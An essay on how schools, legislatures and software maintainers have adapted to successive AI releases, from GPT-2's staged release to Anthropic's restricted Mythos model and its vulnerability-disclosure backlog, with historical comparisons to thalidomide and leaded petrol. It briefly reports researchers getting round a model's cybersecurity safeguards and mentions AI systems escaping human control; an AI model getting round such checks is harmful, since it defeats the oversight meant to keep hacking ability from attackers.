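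OpenAI could not have extended the delay for long. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version five times larger. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI finished its staged release partly to give the field a complete test case. Some later staged releases were much shorter. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

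#### The argument about whether the caution was excessive

OpenAI now attributes its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier view that AGI would arrive in a single jump. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led the company's policy research, rejects this. He says the release already followed iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He fears the new account puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release.

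The documents from 2019 cite the risk of misuse as the reason for the delay, which supports Brundage's account of the motive. His account of the plan has less support, because OpenAI announced in February that it was not releasing the trained model and, according to MIT Technology Review, revised this to a "staged release" only in May. It is harder to tell whether the caution was excessive, because the lack of visible misuse could mean that the danger was never serious, that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be useful to criminals, or that the delay helped.

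### GPT-3 behind a waiting list, ChatGPT open to all

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, keeping the model on its own computers, where it could monitor use and cut people off. From June 2020, approved developers and researchers could use it over the internet. In October 2020, Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues brought together researchers from fields including political science, philosophy and cyber policy to discuss the model, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on that discussion.

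Releasing AI in steps worked well for the developer. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The company had also limited the length of the model's answers to prevent fake articles, then found in a pilot study that the limit made little difference to how often people broke its rules.

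OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. For the next year, anyone in a supported country could register and have the model write an essay. In May 2022 Mike Sharples, a professor of educational technology at Britain's Open University, warned teachers that they would need to rethink assessment because students could do this, but few schools changed anything.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It was free, worked like a messaging app, and was built from a model that had finished training early that year. The Los Angeles school district blocked it within two weeks, and New York City's schools did the same in early January 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate in May. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,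 the European Union "scrambled" to change its planned AI Act to cover such models.

The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was easier to use and followed instructions better than the original GPT-3. But by late 2022 the models OpenAI was already selling were not far behind ChatGPT. Schools had ignored those models for a year and reacted when their pupils started using ChatGPT.

Some governments began responding to AI before ChatGPT's release. China issued rules on synthetic media, including labelling requirements, five days before it. EU governments had been discussing since 2021 how their AI law should treat general-purpose systems, and agreed a position on 6 December 2022, too soon after the release to have been a response to it. Specialist officials who followed the research could respond to gradual improvement, while institutions that dealt with the public mostly waited until people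 brought the technology to them.

### Essays and examinations

The school blocks on ChatGPT came quickly but did not last. New York lifted its block in May 2023, after four months, and the schools chancellor conceded that fear had prompted it. While the blocks were in place, pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones and at home.

The next attempt was to detect AI-written text. OpenAI published a new detector in January 2023 that caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the tool in July because of its low accuracy, four years after its own researchers had warned that detection would be difficult. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector in April. Vanderbilt University switched it off in August after calculating that, even at the 1% error rate Turnitin claimed, it would have wrongly flagged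 about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before.

Human markers were little better at spotting AI-written work. In 2023 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers written by GPT-4 to their university's online psychology exams under the names of invented students. Markers did not question 94% of the submissions, and on average graded them higher than real students' work. In surveys by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, the share of undergraduates using AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

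Changing assessments took longer. Australia's university regulator asked every institution for a plan in 2024, and in 2025 the University of Sydney began separating supervised assessments, where staff control which tools students may use, from open ones, where AI is allowed. Supervision lets staff verify who did the work, but it takes staff time and can't easily replace a dissertation. Universities could have started this work in 2020, since supervised exams can prevent students from using weak models as well as strong ones. Slower improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would probably have changed little unless universities had been given a reason to begin.

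### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had used software to replace the performers' faces with those of actresses. Journalists reported on the videos that December, and Reddit banned the deepfakes forum two months later. The harm and its cause were obvious, unlike with social media.

Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent from July 2019, and California let victims sue from January 2020. Other states followed at different times and defined the images differently. Making a convincing fake took many photographs and some technical skill in 2017, but by 2023 a boy could make one on his phone from a single picture of a classmate. In October 2023, girls at schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, discovered that boys had made fake nude images of them.

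Their cases gave Congress named victims who were willing to speak. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and the president signed it on 19 May, almost seven and a half years after the first reports but only eleven months after the bill's introduction. In December 2025 it was still the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills (2025).

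As soon as it was signed, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. Platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not comply.

In January 2026, before the Act's removal duty applied, users of X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature that month, after regulators in several countries had begun to investigate. The Act mostly helps after the damage has begun, since a victim has to discover the image and ask for its removal.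 It also puts no duty on the makers of the software. Adaptation here would mean fewer such images per person with access to the tools, and nobody has yet measured whether that has happened.

### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and remembers enough of past conversations to continue the relationship. Replika, one of the first, became available in 2017. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data, but American regulators did not do the same. The Italian authority acted partly because Replika had no real age check and gave children unsuitable replies.

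Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. His mother sued the company that October. The company announced new safety measures on the day the lawsuit became public, and introduced a separate model for teenagers in December. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A Common Sense Media survey that spring found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

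California's governor signed the state's companion chatbot law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the child every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person, and must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. The day he signed the law, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless the operator could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

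Character.AI went further than the new law. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits were one of several burdens, so the bankruptcy does not prove that liability drove the company out of business. In its December statement on the auction, Character.AI said the platform would keep running under a new owner, but without the accounts and data of under-18s.

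Teenagers can still talk to general-purpose chatbots, which many use for the same purpose. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general modelled the case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta. In Congress, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children in December 2025, some covering AI chatbots. Tech Policy Press reported that the broader bills exposed disagreements between the parties over whether federal law should override state law.

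The product spread gradually, but the lawsuits, the age limit and the California law all came after children had died. One reason is that the conversations are private. A parent or teacher sees a child typing but not the conversation, and the company holds the records that would reveal a pattern across many children.

### AI in election advertising

Legislators in Texas and California acted early, passing laws against deceptive political deepfakes in 2019, when almost none existed. By 2026, more than half the states had some rule on political deepfakes. Many require a label instead of banning them.

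Most political ads made with AI lack those labels. The Wesleyan Media Project counted at least 164 political ads made or altered with AI by 4 September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Six weeks later the count was 220, and spending had reached at least $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads in the previous election cycle. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Fortune, 2026), which is at least 154 ads if that share applies to all 220.

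An AI-generated political ad without a label does not necessarily break the law. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws, under which many ads need none. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, notes that some ads attacking rivals are more obviously fake than others, and viewers hardly need a label on a cartoonish one. However, researchers can only count the ads they recognise as AI-generated, and they are most likely to miss those that are both unlabelled and convincing, so the true share without disclosure may well be higher.

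Courts have also limited what states can do. California's governor signed a stronger law on deceptive election content in September 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it two weeks later, finding that it probably violated freedom of speech. The same month, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule for AI ads. After seven years of warnings, there were many state laws but no national requirement. Campaigns adopted the technology as soon as it became cheap and good enough.

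### General laws on AI

Each of the four responses so far concerned one kind of harm. The European Union was the first large jurisdiction to attempt a general law, which has to cover harms that legislators can't list in advance.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by its use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or exam marking, and had no separate rules for models that can do almost anything. Parliament added some in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a version that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties arrive in stages:

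| Part of the EU AI Act | Original date | Revised date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | February 2025 | – |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | – |
| Commission's power to fine their makers | August 2026 | – |
| Most high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the Council and Parliament reached a deal on the new dates in May 2026. The rules drafted before ChatGPT will therefore take effect later than those added in response to it. Most high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law. The staged timetable was meant to let companies and regulators prepare, but the people writing the standards did not finish in time.

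California's first attempt failed in September 2024, when the governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for catastrophic harm they had not taken reasonable care to prevent. He then convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand a narrower bill, SB 53, to require disclosures from the largest companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The governor signed it that September, and since January 2026 those companies have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and most of its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly require developers of frontier models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, so they do little for teachers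 or deepfake victims.

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and for a time the federal government opposed state regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a marked change in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, followed. It would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, a Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for a vote on their own bill amid what Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) called a panic.

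By 4 December there were three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, more than five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

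The executive branch has moved faster. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalising what the administration already does. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop such arrangements more easily than it could repeal a law. At the state level, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

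### Which responses were quick

The length of each delay below depends on the starting date chosen. For deepfakes, the delay runs from the first public reports; for companion chatbots, from Italy's order against Replika; for election ads, from the first state laws; for the EU, from the Commission's proposal; and for the rest, from ChatGPT's release.

| Problem | First response | Main rule or reform | Years to the main rule |
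| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written schoolwork | School blocks, December 2022 | New forms of assessment, from 2025, incomplete | over 2 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Virginia's law, July 2019 | Federal removal duty, May 2026 | 8.4 |
| Companion chatbots and minors | Italy's order, February 2023 | California's law, January 2026 | 2.9 |
| AI in election ads | State laws, 2019 | No federal rule by the November 2026 election | over 7, unfinished |
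| General-purpose models, EU | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Duties in force, August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Frontier models, California | Vetoed bill, 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 3.1 |
| Frontier models, US Congress | Bills only | None by December 2026 | over 4, unfinished |

Only schools and the Italian data protection authority responded within a year. They already had the power to act and could easily undo a mistake, as was the case with phones in classrooms. New assessments and every major law took several years. The federal deepfake law and the American protections for children using chatbots came only after identifiable young people had been hurt.

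Small steps in capability seem to have triggered few of these responses. GPT-2's staged release helped researchers, and GPT-3's waiting list helped OpenAI, but most institutions began to act when large numbers of people gained access or when a victim came forward. Election advertising is the main exception, since some states passed laws on AI-generated ads years before the ads appeared. Even so, most of the ads researchers found in 2026 had no label.

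## Giving defenders early access: AI and software flaws

Software security was where staged access had its best chance of helping society adapt. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as read private files. The people who maintain the program can remove the flaw, so if they get an AI model that finds flaws before criminals have one, they have both a reason to use the extra time and the ability to act. OpenAI's research partners on GPT-2, by contrast, could not change how a school or a newsroom worked. Anthropic tried giving defenders early access in 2026 with Mythos, the model whose hacking ability changed the debate in Congress.

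### Why a dangerous ability becomes cheap

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out the reasoning for such a head start in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models' parameters and building in safeguards. Toner agreed that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she thought indefinite restriction would fail because of how costs change.

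The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can find out who is building the most powerful models by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop anyone from having a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains a little.

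Toner proposed making better use of what she called the adaptation buffer, the time between when people know a dangerous AI capability is coming and when it is widely available. Governments and companies could use it to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best models and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offered these as sketches because she is not an expert in either field. The buffer gets longer if developers delay wide availability or researchers learn to forecast capabilities sooner.

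Toner acknowledges that this may not work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's ability to cope. Even with one threat, the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to change. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. Her argument covers people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience of that problem.

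### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer for a given ability lasts at most until an open-weight model has it. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, so its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Several organisations have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how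 the models would do against a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a February model on security tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported a longer gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked at general ability. For each open-weight model, it measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open-weight model became available.

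| Source | Models | Ability | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Security | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Security | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Security | about 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Security | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Several leading models at release | General | roughly 2 to 6 |

The tests and models differ too much to establish whether the gap is still narrowing. The gap also varies widely between releases. In Raschka's data, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

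Raschka starts counting when a closed model is released to the public, which leaves out any earlier months when only selected customers could use it. Staged access can add those months to the buffer if competitors don't catch up in that time.

Prices fell even faster than Toner's comparison with a gaming chip suggests. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use the advertised prices for running the models, which are a poor guide to training costs but are what matters to an attacker.

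A buffer of a few months is far too short to pass new laws, since those on deepfakes and companion chatbots took years. But software maintainers can act without waiting for a law, as schools did when they blocked ChatGPT.

### Who could use Mythos, and when

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of an AI model. Many of the partners build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. By 22 May, when Anthropic published its update *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was also using the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It later extended access to 150 more organisations, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

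The general release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, and the public did not get its full hacking ability. In Claude Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems check for cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which answers such requests, went only to Glasswing partners.

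Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone, including its partners. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government cleared Mythos for some American companies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). American defenders therefore lost access to the newer model for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer.

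Meanwhile, competitors were catching up. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The parameters became public later that month. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

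By that account, an open-weight equivalent arrived a little under five months after the Mythos announcement. The gap may have been somewhat longer, because if Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that model was level with the best closed models of early 2026, just before Mythos. Either way, Z.ai's two weeks added little. The software industry normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details.

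### From finding a flaw to fixing it

After a model finds a flaw, several people have to act before anyone is safer. In Anthropic's usual process, an outside security firm confirms that the flaw is real by reproducing it and judges how serious it is. Somebody then reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who design and release a repair, called a patch. Finally, users have to install the patch.

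Anthropic publishes running totals from its search for flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the main figures from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
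| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still waiting tripled. Reports grew by roughly 650 a month and patches by about 100. The 650 is a net figure because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the waiting reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

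Many flaws never reached a maintainer. By November the security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or 17%. They confirmed 94% of those as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or duplicated other findings. Anthropic acknowledges that it has also left many real flaws unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity.

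To get around this bottleneck, Anthropic sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. In October it also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This speeds up reporting, but maintainers now often have to do the checking.

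#### Why the counts of fixes differ

The 12% figure makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each report without identifying the flaw. On 8 September the ledger had about 2,500 entries that Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, so roughly half of the November total was less than two months old, well within the usual 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for the older half, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of those reports. This estimate is rough because Anthropic later removed more duplicates, but new reports clearly explain only part of the low rate.

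VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reached a harsher verdict because it found only 217 fixes. It counted the ledger entries marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic's 629 includes patches for flaws whose details are still secret. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before revealing what it repaired, so that users have time to install it. The totals support this explanation, since Poireault's figures of 4,866 entries reported and 217 fixed add up to 5,083, four short of Anthropic's 5,087. The other 412 patched flaws are probably among the 4,866 and still in the secrecy period.

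VulnCheck probably misreads the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a flaw that repeats another of its own findings, and counts a report of an already known flaw as withdrawn. It counts 419 reports as withdrawn, for that and other reasons.

Neither count includes any flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, which may be the larger part of the benefit. Both also overstate how many people are safe, because a patch protects only those who have installed it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) warn in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that AI makes the delay before installation more dangerous.

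### Paid engineers and volunteers

Organisations with their own security engineers fixed software flaws quickly. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

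These firms did not always need the restricted model. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool based on a weaker model already on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The businesses' flaws may also have been less serious or easier to repair.

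Even a very large company can leave its customers with more work. According to Anthropic, Microsoft said that the number of new patches it releases would keep growing for some time. Microsoft's customers then have to install them, and many organisations test each one first to make sure it doesn't break anything. Most of those customers never had early access to Mythos.

Volunteer maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports when Glasswing began. By May several had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average probably reflects the quickest repairs.

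Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that a huge number of other products use to transfer data. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision. The security firms' 94% confirmation rate covers only findings the firms had reviewed, so it doesn't conflict with these results. VulnCheck links the curl reports to the new scanner, which leaves the review to the maintainer. One project can't establish how accurate unreviewed reports are in general, but it gives an idea of how much work they can create for maintainers.

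Suppose, using invented numbers, that a volunteer who maintains a program alone can spare six hours a week and needs three hours to check a report. Checking 45 reports would take her more than 22 weeks, about as long as the interval between Mythos and GLM-5.3. If 20 of the reported flaws were real and each took six hours to fix, she would need another 20 weeks. A company with five full-time engineers could do all of this work in less than two weeks.

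### More recorded flaws, and a scare in October

The number of known flaws rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosures after Mythos. In early November VulnCheck put the year's total of disclosed flaws at 93,450, of which it could trace only 442, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Many other people were searching for flaws with other models.

A recorded flaw is often good news, because the flaw was already in the software and now somebody can repair it. The number of recorded flaws is therefore a poor measure of how well society is coping. Even rising damage could be compatible with adaptation, if the number of people with access to capable hacking models grew much faster than the damage they did.

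Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. VulnCheck takes the low number as a reason to doubt that Mythos's findings were very dangerous. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project. Two exploited flaws are too few to show which explanation is right, and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

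So many critical flaws became public in October that some people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell, which affected the widely used programming language PHP, and one in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were under strain. He considers this a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He also mentions a major security incident that month at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he thinks the cryptocurrency industry is a poor guide to whether software flaws are causing new harm because it has been hacked so often.

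Once a flaw in such common software is public, each website's security depends on how quickly its operator installs the fix. A large organisation has engineers who can start at once, but the owner of a small shop may not hear about the flaw until the following week.

### What the head start bought

Early access was most useful to organisations that owned the code and employed people to repair it. Mozilla would presumably have fixed the same 271 flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, but attackers could have searched for them at the same time. The delay probably did little to speed up the repairs, but it let defenders go first, and repairs help most when they come before an attack. Whether companies should withhold models at all is a separate dispute, but a few months gave these partners enough time to do useful work.

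Volunteer projects needed more people more than they needed more time. At about 100 patches a month, doubling a five-month buffer would have produced some 500 more patches, but 4,458 reports were still waiting in November. Doubling the number of people who review and repair flaws could have produced as many extra patches in the original five months, and those people would still be there when the next model came out. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort through reports, but the backlog suggests that this help is still much too small.

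Some defences don't require anyone to find or repair a flaw. Anthropic recommends that organisations require a second proof of identity at login, tighten their default settings and keep detailed logs, all of which limit an attacker who gets in through an unpatched flaw. Toner likewise wanted infrastructure operators to rework their security and governments to plan for recovery. None of this requires access to Mythos, so organisations outside Glasswing could also have started in April.

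## Whether sudden shocks bring faster responses than slow spread

Institutions often put off defensive work of this kind until something goes wrong. This suggests that they respond mainly to shocks and get used to harms that grow slowly, which would count against gradual release. Schools' sudden reaction to ChatGPT fits this pattern. The histories of a drug, a fuel additive and the car are much longer-term tests of it.

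### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to a surge in babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that November. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States.

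The United States avoided widespread harm from thalidomide largely because of Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Grünenthal's American partner applied to sell the drug in September 1960. At the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, but Kelsey, who was handling the application, refused to approve it because the safety data were too weak. She was still refusing fourteen months later, when the news came from Germany. The company had meanwhile given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, and about 20,000 patients had taken it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

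Congress then acted quickly. Senator Estes Kefauver had led hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices and extravagant advertising. His bill was in trouble when the Washington Post published Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. Both houses passed a strengthened version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article. The law required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove in controlled studies that it worked.

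The thalidomide disaster explains how quickly this law passed better than what it required. The law made companies prove that their drugs were effective, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the FDA could already reject a drug as unsafe. Kefauver had wanted proof of effectiveness before Congress knew about the injuries, so the disaster helped pass a bill he had already written for other reasons.

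Countries without such a bill took longer, even where far more children had suffered. Britain set up a voluntary system for reviewing new drugs in 1963 and passed a full medicines law in 1968. West Germany tightened its rules in 1964 but did not require proof of effectiveness before sale until 1978, when a law passed in 1976 took effect.

The American case is also evidence that delay helps. Thalidomide reached Germany first, and Americans learned from the injuries there while Kelsey kept it off the US market. But the extra months protected them only because Kelsey had the authority to refuse approval and used it.

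### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol prevents engine knock, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from early 1923. The year before, a chemistry professor had warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

The history of leaded petrol also includes a sudden shock. In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began hallucinating and died within days. Four colleagues soon died too, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

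The committee studied 252 people over seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and asked for more research, but the government did not pay for any. For the next forty years the industry conducted and funded all the studies of the additive.

The response was fast, but it addressed only the concentrated doses that had killed the workers, which a safer factory could prevent. It did not address the small amounts that the public would breathe in for decades. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a government conference in May 1925 that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

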